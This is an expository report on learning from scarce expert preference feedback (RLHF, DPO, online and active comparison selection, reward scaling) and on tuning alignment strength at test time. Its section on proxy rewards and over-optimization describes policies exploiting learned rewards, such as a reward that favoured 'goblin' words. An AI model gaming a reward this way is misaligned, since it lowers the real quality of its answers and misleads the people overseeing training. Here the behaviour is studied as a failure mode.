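# Aligning language models with little expert feedback, and adjusting alignment at test time

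## What do preference-based alignment and test-time alignment mean?

Preference-based alignment trains a language model toward the answers people want. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then makes answers like the ones they picked more likely. Test-time alignment, or inference-time alignment, changes how closely a model's answers match given preferences while the model is running, without retraining its main weights.

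Preference-based alignment becomes difficult when only a few people can judge the answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' outputs over 600,000 times in two years. Even that much feedback comes to only about 5,800 judgments a week, or one for every 40,000 people asking.

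Research is harder still to supervise, because each judgment takes longer. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a model to write thousand-word plans for AI alignment experiments. Training it directly on an expert's scores could take on the order of 100,000 scored samples. The model can produce thousands of plans an hour, and the "expert" could score them fast enough because it was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. A human specialist spending ten minutes on each plan would need about eight years of full-time work to score 100,000.

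In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer, in which case training needs no judges. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that such checks cover only a narrow part of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style. Training for those qualities still requires someone to judge the responses.

### From comparisons to a trained model

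The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error toward a numerical reward, which a designer normally has to write down in advance. Nobody knows how to write down such a reward for "a good answer to a worried patient". The alternative is to infer the objective from qualitative judgments, such as pairwise preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to 2011, when two groups proposed it independently.

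The classic case for language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference model, the starting point from which later training should not stray too far.
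2. *Comparisons.* On a set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, each a judgment of which of two answers is better (also known as a preference label).
3. *Reward model.* The team took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer and added an output that gives a single number. They then trained it to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
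4. *Policy training.* The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy toward higher scores.

No human labelled anything in the last step. RLHF extends human judgment by using the comparisons to train the reward model, which can then score as many answers as the available computing power allows. This worked well enough that the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

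However, 36 comparisons from one ranking are less useful than 36 separate ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass. They also noted that the method had instilled mostly the preferences of their contractors and researchers.

### What a reward means

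To get from choices to scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the judge picks A 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 2.718/(2.718 + 1), or about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

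The predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and comparisons alone cannot show whether the better of two answers is any good.

The formula also treats judges as noisy, which they are. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (The match with the 73% above is a coincidence. If every pair of answers had the same gap, that rate of agreement would put the gap near 1.6: each contractor would pick the better answer about 84% of the time, and two contractors agree when both are right or both wrong.)

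A more doubtful assumption is that all judges share one reward. Liu and colleagues warn that annotators differ in expertise and values, and that ignoring this can bias the learned reward. Suppose half the doctors on a panel want every answer to urge a clinic visit and the other half find that patronising. A single reward model fitted to both groups will represent some compromise between them, and ordinary training then builds that compromise into the language model's weights.

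### The formula that joins the two subjects

Policy training does not simply chase the highest reward. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that doing so makes the model collapse into a degenerate distribution. At the extreme it would give one top-scoring answer every time. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

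$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For each of the policy's own answers, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, then averages the results. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the penalty also keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

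This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) \times \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a patient asks about mixing two drugs, and the reference model has three possible answers. It gives a vague one 60% of the time, an accurate one 30%, and an accurate one that also explains when to call a doctor 10%. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn the probabilities into 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 28%, 38% and 34%. The best answer more than triples its share but still comes second, because the reference model rarely gave it. An answer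 with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward. Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

The reward and β determine how the aligned model differs from the reference model. The reward has to be learned from labels, which is difficult when experts are scarce. β is chosen by hand. Training requires some value of β, but the formula allows a different value at test time. Its inverse, $w = 1/\beta$, is the alignment strength, which is how strongly the reward shifts the reference model's probabilities.

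*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows that raising the factor exp(reward/β) to a power λ has the same effect as training with β/λ in place of β. Apart from the rescaling, that factor is the aligned model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. Anyone who has both models can therefore work out the model that a different β would have produced, and turn alignment up or down without another training run. If the reward is a weighted sum of, say, a caution score and a frankness score, the weights can also be changed without retraining.

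$Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every answer the model could write. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution without computing $Z(x)$, and test-time methods also need approximations. The simplest test-time method is best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around $Z(x)$ in training by running the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

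$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison. It cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The remaining terms express each human choice through the probabilities of two language models, so no separate reward model is needed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on ordinary comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. It doesn't need new answers from the policy during training.

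### Offline and online learning

Offline learning uses labels that people gave once, on an earlier model's answers. The original form of DPO is offline because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand.

Online learning collects labels repeatedly, on the current model's answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built a version at Google DeepMind that collects 64 comparisons, updates both the reward model and the policy, and then collects 64 more on the updated policy's answers. In their experiments, a reward model trained on real human feedback supplied the choices by sampling from the Bradley-Terry formula. They also describe an intermediate method, periodic RLHF, which gathers a large batch of labels with the latest policy, retrains everything from the start, and repeats.

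The word "online" causes confusion because it can also describe methods that collect no new human labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses it for methods in which the policy keeps generating new answers, and a model trained on the original, fixed set of comparisons evaluates them. On four public datasets, these methods generally beat offline ones at the same KL divergence from the reference model, with quality measured by another preference model. So part of the benefit of online training comes from generating new answers, even when no one labels them.

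### Proxy rewards and over-optimization

A proxy reward is any learned or AI-given score used in place of the expert's own judgment. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of one going wrong. The company had trained ChatGPT with a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets that staff later audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Nobody had intended this, and the habit of using these words spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting.

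Over-optimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true quality of answers starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices and optimized a policy against those proxies. The gold score rose at first, then fell even as the policy kept scoring well on the proxy.

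Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

The amount of preference data limits how freely β can be chosen. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the KL divergence that is safe when optimizing a reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to learn that reward. Its experiments also took labels from a large reward model. If the result carries over to people, turning up the alignment strength will cause over-optimization sooner in a model trained on a few hundred expert judgments than in one trained on a hundred thousand.

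### Scarce labels and scarce computing

Researchers call a method "efficient" if it needs fewer expert labels or if it needs less computing. Only needing fewer labels helps a hospital that has just three specialists to provide them. This report calls a method data-efficient if it needs few expert labels to reach a given level of performance.

DPO is the clearest example of a method that saves computation without reducing the need for labels. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as computationally lightweight, and it is, but nothing in its derivation lowers the number of comparisons required. DPO may even need more of them, since Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when labels are the main constraint. Asghari and colleagues found that online training without a reward model improved somewhat on offline RLHF, though much less than online training with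 one. Realignment at decoding time likewise saves training runs but doesn't reduce the amount of labelling.

Saving expert labels often takes more computing. In periodic RLHF, shorter intervals between retraining give better performance for the same number of labels, but each extra round requires training new models from scratch. Ye and Benton deliberately made this trade-off in one of their methods, where a weaker model did the routine grading under written instructions. In the set-up for their smaller model, they tried 20 versions of the instructions in parallel and kept the three that best matched the expert's judgments (the expert was again a stronger AI model). They also had the grader mark every answer six times and averaged the results. All of this used more computing, but the parallel search needed no additional expert judgments.

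## Why does learning from comparisons take so many of them?

Learning from comparisons takes so many of them for four reasons. Each choice carries little information, a reward model has many unknowns to estimate, the labels may cover the wrong answers, and people differ in what they want.

### How much one choice reveals

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip, and less when labellers are unreliable. When labellers agree with each other 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, a choice carries roughly 0.37 bits of information about which answer is better. If people split 60/40, it carries only 0.03 bits.

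Rankings also provide limited information. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, even though it contains 36 comparisons.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two answers people prefer. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a preference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. She needs about 200 independent choices if the true split is 60/40, and about 780 if it is 55/45. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of choices needed, because the random variation in the observed split shrinks only with the square root of that number.

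At 200 choices each, a thousand 60/40 pairs would take 200,000 choices, and she would still know nothing about the next pair. A reward model avoids this by sharing information between pairs. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues set out, the language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Logistic regression (a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome) then fits the weights using the difference between the two answers' features, and a weight learned from one pair applies to every other pair.

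Suppose that telling patients when to call a doctor gives an answer a 60% chance of being preferred wherever that advice appears, and that the other differences between answers cancel out on average. Then 200 different pairs, judged once each, can establish the effect about as well as 200 judgments of a single pair. The result also applies to unlabelled prompts.

Ordinary labellers agree fairly well on simple comparisons. In *TaP* (2025), annotators chose the better of two answers to each of 300 prompts, or called a tie, and agreed nearly 80% of the time. Agreement can be much lower on other tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers with human coders on text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.199 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling text differs from comparing answers, so this number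 can't be converted into a percentage like InstructGPT's, but it is a reason not to assume that any paid crowd will be as consistent as OpenAI's contractors.

### The number of unknowns

Sharing weights between pairs replaces millions of separate questions with fewer weights, but there can still be thousands of them. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

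Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, prove a limit on how quickly any method can learn in this setting. Their measure is the shortfall: how far the learned policy's score, counting both the reward and the KL penalty, falls below the best possible score. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, every method faces some problem on which

$$\text{shortfall} \;\geq\; \text{constant} \times \sqrt{\frac{d^2}{n}}.$$

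A rough calculation gives the same formula. If $n$ comparisons are spread evenly over $d$ features, each feature gets $n/d$ of them, and the error in its weight is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The square root of the sum of the $d$ squared errors is then about $\sqrt{d} \times \sqrt{d/n} = \sqrt{d^2/n}$.

Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Bose and colleagues prove the same rate for offline and online learning, so collecting fresh labels doesn't improve the rate in the worst case.

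Practice is usually far from this worst case. The offline theorem applies only when there are at least $d^2$ comparisons, or about 17 million for 4,096 features, but reward models become useful with far fewer. This is probably because pretraining has already arranged the features so that a small number of them account for most of what people care about. The effective number of unknowns is then much smaller than $d$, though it can't be determined from the size of the model.

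Some analyses find that the KL penalty makes learning faster. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) show that the number of labels needed to reach a small shortfall ε can be proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Halving the shortfall then takes only twice as many labels.

Without a penalty, a slight error in the learned reward can rank the wrong answer first, and the policy then gives that answer every time. The penalty limits the effect of such an error to a small change in the policy's probabilities. Because the objective is smooth and the best policy maximizes it, the loss from a small change is proportional to the square of that change. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the loss shrinks like $1/n$.

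This result assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the method considers, and that the reference model already produces a wide enough range of answers. The faster rate also begins only once the shortfall ε is below roughly β. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is proportional to the smaller of $w/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $w = 1/\beta$ is the alignment strength, and the two are equal when ε equals β. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy would therefore have to be nearly optimal before the faster rate applied.

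This is consistent with the result of Bose and colleagues, whose worst case includes the choice of β, since a weak enough penalty removes the advantage. A strong penalty helps partly by changing which policy is best. That policy is then close to the reference model, so there is less to learn.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves similarly fast rates for a method that acts on its current best estimate and makes no special effort to explore uncertain answers. The result relies on the penalty, which keeps each answer's probability within a factor of $\exp(w)$ of its probability under the reference model when rewards are between 0 and 1. The online guarantee also worsens in proportion to $\exp(w)$, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The theorem explains why a simple method can work, but it isn't useful for deciding how many labels to buy.

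### Answers that the labels never covered

Suppose a model gives an excellent answer to a certain kind of question once in 10,000 tries. A thousand comparisons contain 2,000 of its answers, with about an 18% chance that even one is excellent. The labels may rank the mediocre answers very accurately, but the reward for an excellent answer would still be a guess. If a better model gives excellent answers 1% of the time, 100 comparisons of its answers will include about two.

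Theorists call this problem coverage. Kim and colleagues measure it with a number $C$, which compares how much the features vary among the target policy's answers with how much they vary among the answers people labelled. $C$ is 1 when the labelled answers come from the target policy, and higher when they leave out differences found among the target policy's answers.

An offline method can provably need at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reduce the error in its weights to $\varepsilon$. Online DPO, which labels a fresh batch of the current policy's answers in each round, needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$ comparisons. $R$ is an upper bound on the distance between the target's weights and the reference model's. In the worst case, $C$ grows exponentially with $R$.

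If $R = 7$, the worst-case $C$ is about 1,100. For an error of 0.1, the offline formula then gives about 110,000 comparisons and the online formula about 4,900. Both formulas leave out constants and some other factors, so these figures are not budgets for a real project. They do show that poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons offline, but only the work in each round online.

Online learning helps because each round improves the data for the next. The first batch moves the policy a little toward the target, so the policy's new answers cover the target better and the second batch is more informative. But the first batch still has to come from the reference model and contain on the order of $C$ comparisons. If the reference model almost never produces a good answer, online learning needs many comparisons to get started.

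Kim and colleagues also tested online DPO, using reward models in place of human labellers. On a standard chat benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after an adjustment for length. Offline DPO raised this to 41%, and three rounds of online DPO raised it to 45%. In a separate experiment on summaries, online DPO kept improving over five rounds while offline DPO got worse after its first pass through the data. Because the online version received new labels each round while the offline version made five passes over the first set, this comparison doesn't measure a saving in labels.

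Part of the coverage problem can be solved without new labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO has a weakness that RLHF with a separate reward model avoids. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives only the first two. DPO learns from labels on those two and may slightly underrate both. Their probabilities then add up to less than 100%, and the remainder goes to the third answer, which may be nonsense. The training data doesn't correct this because nobody has judged the third answer.

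In RLHF, the model generates answers during training and the KL penalty applies to them, which discourages the third answer. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference model to cover every answer that a policy might give. RLHF needs it to cover only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded.

They then added a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own unlabelled answers, to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44% to 51%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. Both methods used the same labels, so the improvement came from extra computing, which is usually easier to get than an expert's time.

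Old labels can also reduce the number of new ones needed. Bose and colleagues propose a method that combines an existing dataset with new comparisons, directing the new labels at what the old ones left uncertain. In their analysis, $d^2$ in the formula becomes $d$ times the number of directions among the features that the old data covers poorly. If the old data covers a quarter of the directions poorly, the same number of new labels gives half the shortfall. This counts only the new labels, which is fair for a hospital that can download a public dataset. Their experiment was a simulation with an artificial reward and no language model, but the combined method also did better there when they counted old and new labels together.

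### Different people, different rewards

All of these results assume there is one set of preferences to learn. Suppose votes on a pair of answers split 60/40. Everyone might have a slight, noisy leaning toward the first answer, or 60% of people might always prefer it while 40% always prefer the second. A Bradley-Terry model assigns the same reward difference in both cases. More votes from new people will measure the 60% more precisely but won't show which explanation is right.

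Telling noise from real disagreement takes several labels on each pair or repeated labels from the same people, and many datasets have neither. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per answer to estimate disagreement, and notes that in many open datasets each annotator rates a separate set of answers. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, is an exception. It has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowd workers. That makes about 42,000 labels, four times as many as one label per pair would require.

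Learning a separate reward for each person is even harder. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour. The median participant made 67 comparisons, a third of the number needed to confirm a 60/40 preference on a single pair, so any model of one participant has to rely heavily on data from the others.

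Preferences also vary between tasks, but perhaps less than one would expect. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on votes from across Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and another on votes from its mathematics forum alone. The two did about equally well at predicting which answers real chatbot users would prefer (62.8% and 62.9%). What makes an answer good on a mathematics forum seems to overlap a lot with what makes it good elsewhere. The test didn't address whether this extends to judgments that only a specialist can make.

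### What larger datasets buy

InstructGPT's 2022 rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, many of them overlapping. Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data has about 170,000. Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023.

The very large collections since then have tended to use signals that take less effort to collect. Wang and colleagues assembled 15 million pairs in 2025 by taking two replies to the same Stack Exchange question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred. Datasets stay small where each comparison takes more effort. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced a set of 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, which its authors believe is the largest open collection of its kind. They kept only comparisons where the user had spent between one and ten minutes trying out the two sites, so the set took at least 114 hours of people's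 time.

Some kinds of extra data help more than others. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied the training data for a reward model on mathematics, where the labels recorded whether a solution was correct. For the same total number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. With 40 solutions to each question, performance rose almost in a straight line as they went from an eighth of their 11,000 questions to all of them. If the same holds for preferences, an expert with limited time should judge many prompts, with only a few answers to each.

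Performance levelled off much sooner in the next stage of training. Hou and colleagues trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then barely moved. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that results got worse as the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% and 50%. Both studies show that training on more prompts won't make up for an inaccurate reward. Because they added prompts rather than human labels at this stage, their results don't imply that labels stop being useful.

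*WorldPM* is a more direct test of preference data, at a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on their 15 million pairs. As the data grew, the models got steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. The largest model also kept improving on questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, while the smallest did not. But on tests of subjective preference, none of the models improved steadily, whether the test labels came from chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

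The forum votes and the test labels may reward different styles. At first, the models relied heavily on length. Very early in training, one model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. Its accuracy when the preferred answer was shorter then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the data by the same factor. A model can learn that longer answers are usually better from very few comparisons, and most of the remaining comparisons go toward learning the exceptions.

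Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on three smaller datasets, with and without first training on the forum votes. The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter model picked the preferred answer without forum training (left of each arrow) and with it (right).

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot users' choices | Planted flaws | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | 64.8% → 66.7% | 83.1% → 89.8% | 72.8% → 77.7% |
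| 100,000 comparisons | 65.1% → 66.9% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 73.7% → 77.8% |
| 800,000 comparisons | 68.1% → 68.9% | 87.9% → 87.5% | 87.8% → 86.2% |

Without forum training, using over a hundred times as many comparisons raised accuracy on users' choices by only 3.4 points. Forum training produced more than half of that improvement with the smallest dataset, without any extra paid labels. With 800,000 comparisons, it helped much less and slightly worsened results on two of the three tests. The datasets differ in more than size (GPT-4 labelled the middle one), so the results don't cleanly measure the value of each extra label. But they suggest that cheap public votes are most useful to people with few labels of their own.

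### What a better algorithm can change

Better algorithms can help most with coverage. They can generate fresh answers, penalise drift on unlabelled answers, and direct new labels to the gaps in old data. But they still need many comparisons if the starting model almost never gives a good answer. That problem calls for a better reference model, such as one first trained to imitate expert demonstrations.

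Pretraining and cheap votes from non-experts can also reduce the number of unknowns by setting most of the weights before an expert sees anything. The expert then only has to correct what is specific to her field.

An expert who only chooses between two answers can give at most one bit of information per comparison. An algorithm can save the expert time by skipping pairs whose outcome it could have predicted, but to get more than one bit per question, it has to ask for something other than a choice between two answers.

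Once there are enough labels to measure how much experts disagree, handling the disagreement is a matter of choice rather than statistics. If a panel of doctors is split over whether to urge clinic visits, someone has to decide whether to average the two views, pick one, or let each doctor have a different model.

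## Does choosing which comparisons to ask for save labels?

Choosing which comparisons to ask for can save labels, but how many depends on what the labels are used to train and which baseline the chosen pairs are compared with. In one experiment with simulated judges, it cut the number of labels tenfold. In another, it did no better than picking pairs at random.

In active learning, an algorithm requests labels for the unlabelled examples it would learn most from. Suppose a reward model predicts that a doctor will prefer answer A to answer B, and such predictions are right 95% of the time. Her choice then carries only 0.29 bits of information, so it makes sense to ask her about a different comparison.

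Asking about a pair where the model predicts 50% can also waste the labeler's time. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, and a model's two responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Anyone choosing between those would be choosing at random, so the prediction should stay near 50% however many labels are collected.

A pair is useful to label when the probability that one answer beats the other is still unknown. Suppose two reward models fit all the labels so far equally well, but one gives A a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, the same as for the two "positive" answers, but here a single choice shifts the odds between the two models to nine to one and provides about 0.53 bits of information about which is right. Active learning therefore needs a measure of what the reward model hasn't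 learned yet, separate from the noise in people's choices.

Theorists call this setting a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. In a dueling bandit, the player picks two options and sees only which one wins. In a contextual bandit, the options change each round, just as the possible answers change with each prompt. A classic strategy is double Thompson sampling. It draws a reward function at random from those consistent with the data so far and picks the answer that function scores highest, then draws another function to pick the second answer in the same way.

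Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested several strategies for choosing comparisons in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. Double Thompson sampling reached high performance with far fewer queries than unguided selection. A strategy that chose comparisons only for the information they would provide did well early on but later fell far behind. The experiments trained only the reward model and kept the language model fixed.

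### Google DeepMind's online method

Asghari and colleagues extended this work by training the policy at the same time. Their method repeats five steps.

1. *Generate answers.* The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. It picks each token at random from the five likeliest, so the answers differ.
2. *Measure uncertainty.* One hundred small reward networks each predict who would win in every possible pair of answers.
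3. *Choose a pair.* Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. The algorithm sends the judge the pair on which the hundred predictions vary most.
4. *Update the reward model.* The 64 new choices adjust the main reward model and the small networks.
5. *Update the policy.* The main reward model scores answers, and the policy shifts toward those with higher scores. The next batch of answers comes from this new policy.

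The reward model in step 2 is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, here a number from 0 to 100, that selects one of many predictions. Zero gives the ordinary reward. Each other number adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Where there are labels, training makes the second network compensate for the first, so the hundred predictions converge. On unfamiliar answers, the second network doesn't fully compensate for the first, so the predictions spread out. Together, these networks add less than 5% to the model's nine billion parameters.

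The policy update in step 5 follows

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \kappa\,\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, \pi).$$

$p$ is the predicted probability that answer $y$ beats the answer paired with it, and $\nabla$ is the direction in which to change the policy's weights. The anchor $\bar{\pi}$ is a running average of the policy's recent versions, and the constant κ sets how strongly the update holds the policy near it. κ differs from the β of the earlier formulas because the anchor moves with the policy, while the reference model is fixed. 1/κ therefore can't serve as the alignment strength.

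Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. If $p$ is 0.7, then without the nudge the better answer gets a push of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. If ε were 0.05, the pushes would be +0.25 and −0.15. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy avoids the worst of the collapse, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge.

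The experiments show that the nudge works, but not why. One likely reason is that, as Song and colleagues found, when DPO lowers the probability of one answer, that probability can move to answers nobody has judged. Raising an answer's probability moves probability to that specific answer.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They measured its win rate against the same model before RLHF on 1,000 other prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched offline RLHF with 200,000 labels.

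A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices, so no people took part, and the same model computed the win rates. It is much larger than the Gemma model, so its preferences were not trivially easy to learn. But it has a single, stable reward, whereas people on a real panel disagree and get tired. If the policy had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator, its win rate would have risen anyway.

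The tenfold figure also combines the gains from updating online and from choosing which pairs to label. Asghari and colleagues ran an online version that used the same nudge but labelled two of the 16 answers at random. This version did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing the most uncertain pair did better again. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also reads the win-rate curves as showing that online updating explains only part of the improvement. So choosing pairs has its own effect, but accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The more elaborate reward network doesn't explain the difference, since the other methods gained nothing from a similar one.

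Periodic RLHF also beat offline RLHF overall, but the two were still identical at 20,000 labels because periodic RLHF retrained the policy only every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. A comparison with a shorter interval would have been a harder test.

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. The offline runs stopped at 200,000 labels, and a billion is 5,000 times more. The projection fits each method's win rate with the curve

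$$\text{win rate} = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each method. A larger $b$ means that the win rate approaches 100% faster.

For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and at 1.5 it would be about 70-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If either one levels off before that point, the projected ratio is meaningless.

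By Asghari and colleagues' account, earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

### Why a large gap can teach more than a close call

The most uncertain pair isn't always the best one to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which pairs of answers to label. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 open-weight models in 12 families, estimated the answers' rewards with an epistemic neural network, and chose one pair per prompt. They used the labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

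A large language model supplied the labels by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average counted as preferred. These scores may not closely match an expert's judgment.

Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules meant to select pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two plausible reward functions, then takes the best answer under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest quality gap consistent with the uncertainty estimates. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the DPO model and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

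| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
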